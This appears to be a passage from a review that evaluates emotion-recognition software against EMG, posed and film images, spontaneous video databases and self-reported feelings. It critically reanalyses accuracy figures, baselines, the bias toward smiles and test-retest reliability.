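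Hsu and Sato also tested whether each program could tell trials with mimicry from trials without it. FaceReader had an F1 of 0.62 and Py-Feat had 0.65. Judging from the published figures, mimicry occurred in about 57% of trials, so always reporting mimicry would have given an F1 of 0.72.

OpenFace's AU12 score stayed at exactly zero in 45% of trials, although the software had detected the face and its other scores looked normal. In the remaining trials, its F1 was 0.73, the highest of the three, but it also falsely detected mimicry in 76% of the trials without any. Its AU12 score tended to drift upwards during a trial, even when the viewer was watching a frown.

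Averages over many trials were more useful. The electrodes showed more mimicry of live smiles than of recorded ones, and all three programs detected the same difference. The electrodes also showed a stronger response to recorded smiles than to recorded frowns. Py-Feat detected this smaller difference, but it narrowly missed statistical significance in the FaceReader and OpenFace scores. A researcher who used either of those two programs alone might have concluded that recorded smiles had no effect.

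Software that misses faint smiles could make a reduced response look like no response. This could be a serious problem in research on autism or schizophrenia, where EMG studies have found weaker mimicry.

The study could not test frowns, because electrodes and tape on the forehead reduced detection of AU4 to chance. Shepelenko and colleagues' results also suggest that electrodes interfere with the software, so the programs might track smiles somewhat better on an uncovered face.

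### Late and missing responses

*Measuring facial mimicry* (Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) found a longer delay when comparing AFFDEX with EMG. Thirty-three adults watched computer-made videos in which a neutral face became happy or angry over two seconds. The viewers' smile muscles became more active about 0.4 seconds after a happy video began, but AFFDEX's AU12 score started to rise only at about 1.2 seconds. The two measures then correlated at up to 0.54.

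This 0.8-second delay could occur even if the program analysed every frame instantly. Suppose a viewer's smile grows steadily from 0.4 to 2.0 seconds, and the program detects smiles only above a fixed strength. If this smile reaches that strength halfway through its growth, the program will detect it at 1.2 seconds. A fainter smile growing over the same period would be detected later, or not at all. Researchers therefore can't correct the timing by subtracting a fixed delay, and a group with weaker smiles could wrongly appear to react more slowly.

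The movements in this study were faint. AFFDEX's average AU12 score peaked at 6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Westermann and colleagues compare this with a study by Kulke and colleagues, in which people deliberately imitated happy faces and the score reached 70. They also cite a study in which human coders saw mimicry of a smile after about 0.8 seconds, which suggests that some of AFFDEX's delay is avoidable. However, that study used different videos and participants, and nobody coded the AFFDEX recordings by hand.

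Angry videos raised the activity of the frown muscle, but AFFDEX's scores for AU4 and anger did not change. This is weak evidence against the program because skin-coloured patches may have hidden signs of a frown. The researchers had added the patches to every frame of the video to cover the electrodes, after the program's tracking points jumped to them from the eyebrows below.

In a 2021 study of FaceReader 7, which Hsu and Sato summarise, Höfling and colleagues used the program's valence score instead of relying on the brow alone. The score detected a response when people deliberately imitated emotional faces, but only EMG detected one when they simply watched the faces. In the same group's 2020 study, FaceReader's valence score did respond when people looked at emotional scenes, but later and more weakly than EMG.

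Software is a reasonable substitute for electromyography (EMG) electrodes when smiles are visible and the researcher needs an average. EMG is much better for faint responses and precise timing.

### Laboratory pictures and film stills

EMG can confirm that a muscle moved but not that an emotion label is right. The most common standard for checking labels is the emotion that an actor tried to show or that researchers tried to produce in participants.

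Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021), in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, tested FaceReader 8, Face++ and Microsoft's since-withdrawn Azure service on 1,246 laboratory pictures of posed emotions and 1,387 stills from films. The programs chose among six emotions and "neutral". The paper's accuracy figures leave out images for which a program gave no usable result, so the last column here counts those as failures.

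| Program | Laboratory pictures correct | Film stills without a result | Film stills correct, where analysed | Film stills correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 8 | 97% | 74% | 31% | 8% |
| Azure | 81% | 20% | 57% | 45% |
| Face++ | 79% | 0.5% | 32% | 32% |

FaceReader was the best program on the laboratory pictures but gave a correct answer for only one in twelve of the film stills. Some of its results are missing because the researchers discarded images that the program rated as poor in quality. Face++ analysed nearly every still but got two-thirds of them wrong.

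The stills were also harder for people. The 101 volunteers who labelled samples of both sets also chose "neutral" more often for the stills. Overall, they performed about as well as Azure on the stills, but they were clearly better than all three programs at recognising anger and fear. Part of the software's loss of accuracy therefore comes from pictures that people also find ambiguous.

Film stills fall between posed and spontaneous expressions. The volunteers rated them as more genuine than the laboratory pictures (5.6 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but the people in them are still actors, who want an audience to understand what their character feels. Someone watching a film alone doesn't have that motive. The labels came from a search of film subtitles for words that suggest emotion, and human coders then checked the results.

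Küntzler and colleagues also cite Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues' 2020 comparison of eight commercial programs, in which people read natural expressions better than the software did. AFFDEX was among the better programs on spontaneous expressions, which makes its results in a later test more striking.

### AFFDEX on five spontaneous databases

*A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) tested AFFDEX 1.0 on 250 video clips from five databases: BINED, BP4D, DISFA, EB+ and Emognition. Most clips show people watching emotional films, and others show people doing tasks or touching things. The researchers chose 50 clips for each of five emotions, half of men and half of women. They left out anger because there were too few examples.

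AFFDEX gave the expected label to 34.4% of the clips. The researchers compare this with the 20% expected from guessing among five emotions. But AFFDEX could also label clips as anger, and the published figures imply that it gave 12 clips a label outside the five. Guessing among all six emotions would be right about 17% of the time.

The average does not show the very large difference between happiness and everything else. The last column of the table is reconstructed from the published error rates.

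| Target emotion | Clips | Correct | Labelled "happiness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 50 | 47 (94%) | 47 |
| Surprise | 50 | 12 (24%) | 22 |
| Disgust | 50 | 12 (24%) | 27 |
| Fear | 50 | 8 (16%) | 29 |
| Sadness | 50 | 7 (14%) | 7 |

The 94% figure is accurate but very misleading on its own. AFFDEX labelled 132 clips "happiness", but only 47 of them (35.6%) were meant to show it. It gave this label to more than half of the clips meant to show fear or disgust.

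The share of "happiness" labels that were right, 35.6%, depends on how many clips of each emotion the researchers chose. AFFDEX labelled 94% of the happiness clips and 42.5% of the others "happiness". If half of the clips had been meant to show happiness, as might be true of clips of a comedy audience, about 69% of those labels would have been right without any improvement in the program.

The researchers modelled each emotion score from the program's own action unit scores. AU12 carried 74% of the total weight for happiness, far more than AU6, the cheek movement that often accompanies a smile of enjoyment. The program's happiness score is therefore largely a measure of AU12. The disgust and fear scores also relied mostly on one unit each, AU9 (nose wrinkler) and AU5 (upper lid raiser).

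Many of the wrong "happiness" labels probably came from real smiles, so a better smile detector would not correct them. In BP4D, human coders marked AU12 in 56% of frames, even though the tasks ranged from amusement to physical pain. People may smile because a film is absurd, they feel awkward on camera, or something disgusting is also funny.

About a fifth of the film stills were labelled "happy", much the same proportion as in the AFFDEX test, but when the three programs called a still "happy", they were right 76% to 92% of the time. The comparison is loose because the programs were different, but the gap between the results is what one would expect if actors mostly smile to show happiness and other people smile for many reasons.

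AFFDEX recognised the emotion in 50 of 125 clips of men (40.0%) and 36 of 125 clips of women (28.8%), a statistically significant difference. Disgust accounts for eight of the 14 clips separating the two groups, because the program recognised it in ten of 25 men but only two of 25 women. For the other four emotions together, it was right for 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women, a difference that could easily be chance. Hand coding the same clips would show whether the women smiled more at the disgusting films or the program missed their wrinkled noses.

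The researchers also found that AFFDEX did better on expressions that resembled the textbook prototypes and worse on ambiguous ones. But they calculated both resemblance and ambiguity from AFFDEX's own output, so the result is partly circular. A clip counts as ambiguous when AFFDEX gives similar scores to several emotions, and we would expect more mistakes on such clips.

The test's results may not fully apply to current software, partly because AFFDEX 1.0 is old. Its developers described version 2.0 in 2022. A newer version might detect faint movements better, but it would make the same mistake about nervous smiles if it kept the same rule for happiness.

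The second is that the researchers averaged each score over the whole clip, which lasted from 5 seconds to over 2 minutes, and labelled the clip with the emotion that had the highest average. Suppose someone in a 60-second clip looks terrified for 3 seconds, with a fear score of 90, and smiles mildly for 10 seconds, with a happiness score of 40. The averages are 4.5 for fear and 6.7 for happiness, so the clip is labelled happy. If the label came from the highest score at any moment, it would be fear. A single false alarm could decide the label under that rule, but comparing the two rules would have shown how much the averaging mattered.

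Finally, the test used the target emotion as the correct answer. Some people who watched a frightening film may not have been frightened, and AFFDEX may have been right about a few of them. Emognition includes participants' own reports, so researchers could rescore at least those clips against what people said they felt.

### Reported feelings

Two recent studies compared emotion labels from neural networks with people's own reports of their feelings. The networks labelled emotions directly from faces, without coding action units, so the studies test how well software infers feelings, not how well it detects facial movements.

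Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, asked 20 people aged 22 to 90 to each hold two short conversations with a humanoid robot. A language model generated the robot's lines, which were meant to evoke a particular emotion. When participants reported afterwards what they had felt, they most often chose happiness (14 of the 40 conversations), calmness (9) or attention (8), but the face classifier returned disgust 14 times and anger 11 times.

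The classifier had no category for calmness or attention, so it could have labelled only the remaining 21 conversations correctly. It matched the reported feeling in five of them (23.8%). Guessing would give 16.7%, and with so few conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 45%. Always answering "happiness" would have been right in 14 of the 21.

Dragut and colleagues blame a "poker face" effect, in which people concentrate when they talk to a machine and the classifier misclassifies their serious or furrowed faces as hostile. This is plausible, since AU4 occurs in both concentration and anger. But no human coder checked the faces, so the classifier may have worked badly on this footage.

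The language model also judged participants' emotions from their words, and it matched 45% of the 40 reports. On the 21 conversations where the face classifier could have been right, the language model was right in at least 15. But the same model had steered the conversations, always towards happiness in the second round, after which 12 of the 20 people reported happiness. This gave it an advantage, because it could have matched some reports by guessing the emotion it was steering towards.

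van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, did check the faces. They put 32 people in a moving simulator that imitated a ride in a self-driving car. During the ride, participants turned a dial to show how comfortable they felt. Comfort fell most when the car cornered and braked hard for a pedestrian, and the researchers analysed the faces of 24 people in that condition.

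Fifteen of the 24 people showed no detectable reaction. Among the other nine, the classifier reported happiness in eight and surprise in four. It never reported fear as the strongest emotion. The researchers watched the recordings and found that the classifier had described the visible expressions correctly and had not missed any obvious reaction. Most of the people who felt unsafe did not look afraid, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped.

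The result applies to mild discomfort in a simulator, where nobody was in real danger. The researchers excluded eight people, some because their ratings were inconsistent and others because factors such as glasses, looking down and skin tone kept the software from reading their faces reliably.

The researchers also tried a second classifier, which labelled every face in the simulator "neutral". It gave the same label to the researchers' own faces when they pulled exaggerated expressions at a webcam. A study that relied on this classifier alone would have wrongly reported that nobody reacted. Any study that finds no expression should first show that its software can detect one under the same conditions.

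### Following one person's feelings

Many uses of emotion software require a score that rises and falls with one person's feelings. Averages across people, such as those in Shepelenko and colleagues' study, can't show whether it does.

The simulator study came closer, because every participant gave a continuous rating. But for most of them the classifier's label stayed "neutral" throughout, so it couldn't follow changes in what they felt. Küntzler and colleagues describe a more favourable result from Höfling and colleagues' 2020 study. FaceReader's scores correlated strongly with people's ratings of pleasant scenes, but there was no evidence that the scores were valid for unpleasant ones. This matches the EMG results, where software followed smiles better than frowns.

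Testing the link within each person takes many ratings. Suppose the true correlation between someone's feelings and their facial scores is 0.30, the average that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between the intensities of emotions and predicted expressions. With 30 separate moments, the estimate could plausibly fall between about −0.07 and 0.60. Narrowing the margin to about 0.1 either way would take more than 300 moments. Neighbouring seconds of video don't count as separate moments, because feelings and expressions change slowly. Researchers would probably need to record people over days or weeks, which is practical only with software.

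### Repeating the measurement

A score used to follow someone over time should also stay the same when nothing has changed. Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, tested this with a commercial Japanese program that labels expressions positive, neutral or negative. Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 30 made each expression for 30 seconds, and again half an hour later. The table gives the kappas.

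| Comparison | First session with second | Label with requested expression |
|---|---|---|
| All three categories | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Positive and neutral only | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Negative and neutral only | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Like FaceReader and AFFDEX, the program did better with smiles. It was consistent and accurate for positive expressions but neither for negative ones, which it did not distinguish from neutral faces significantly better than chance.

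Much of the disagreement between sessions in the first column must come from differences in the recordings, because software normally gives the same output for the same file. Participants asked for a negative expression were free to look sad, frustrated or disgusted. Someone who chose sadness the first time and disgust the second would lower the kappa even if the program coded both expressions correctly. Human coding of both sessions would separate changes in the face from errors in the software.

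The study also shows why asking people whether they agree with a label is a poor test. Participants said the program's result matched their intended expression in 85% of the negative blocks, and the researcher agreed in 70%. Yet the kappa for telling negative from neutral was only 0.15. The raters judged a result the program had already given, which may have made them more willing to accept it. Asking them to label the expression first would avoid this.

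Spontaneous reactions are even harder to repeat. Each participant in the driving simulator experienced the hard braking for the pedestrian twice, and their comfort ratings were fairly consistent. Of the nine people whose faces reacted, only one showed the same expression equally strongly both times. About half of the others reacted more weakly the second time, and the rest did not show a similar reaction. van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the braking no longer surprised them. Test-retest reliability for spontaneous expressions may therefore be low because people have become used to the situation, even when the software is accurate and they report feeling much the same as before.
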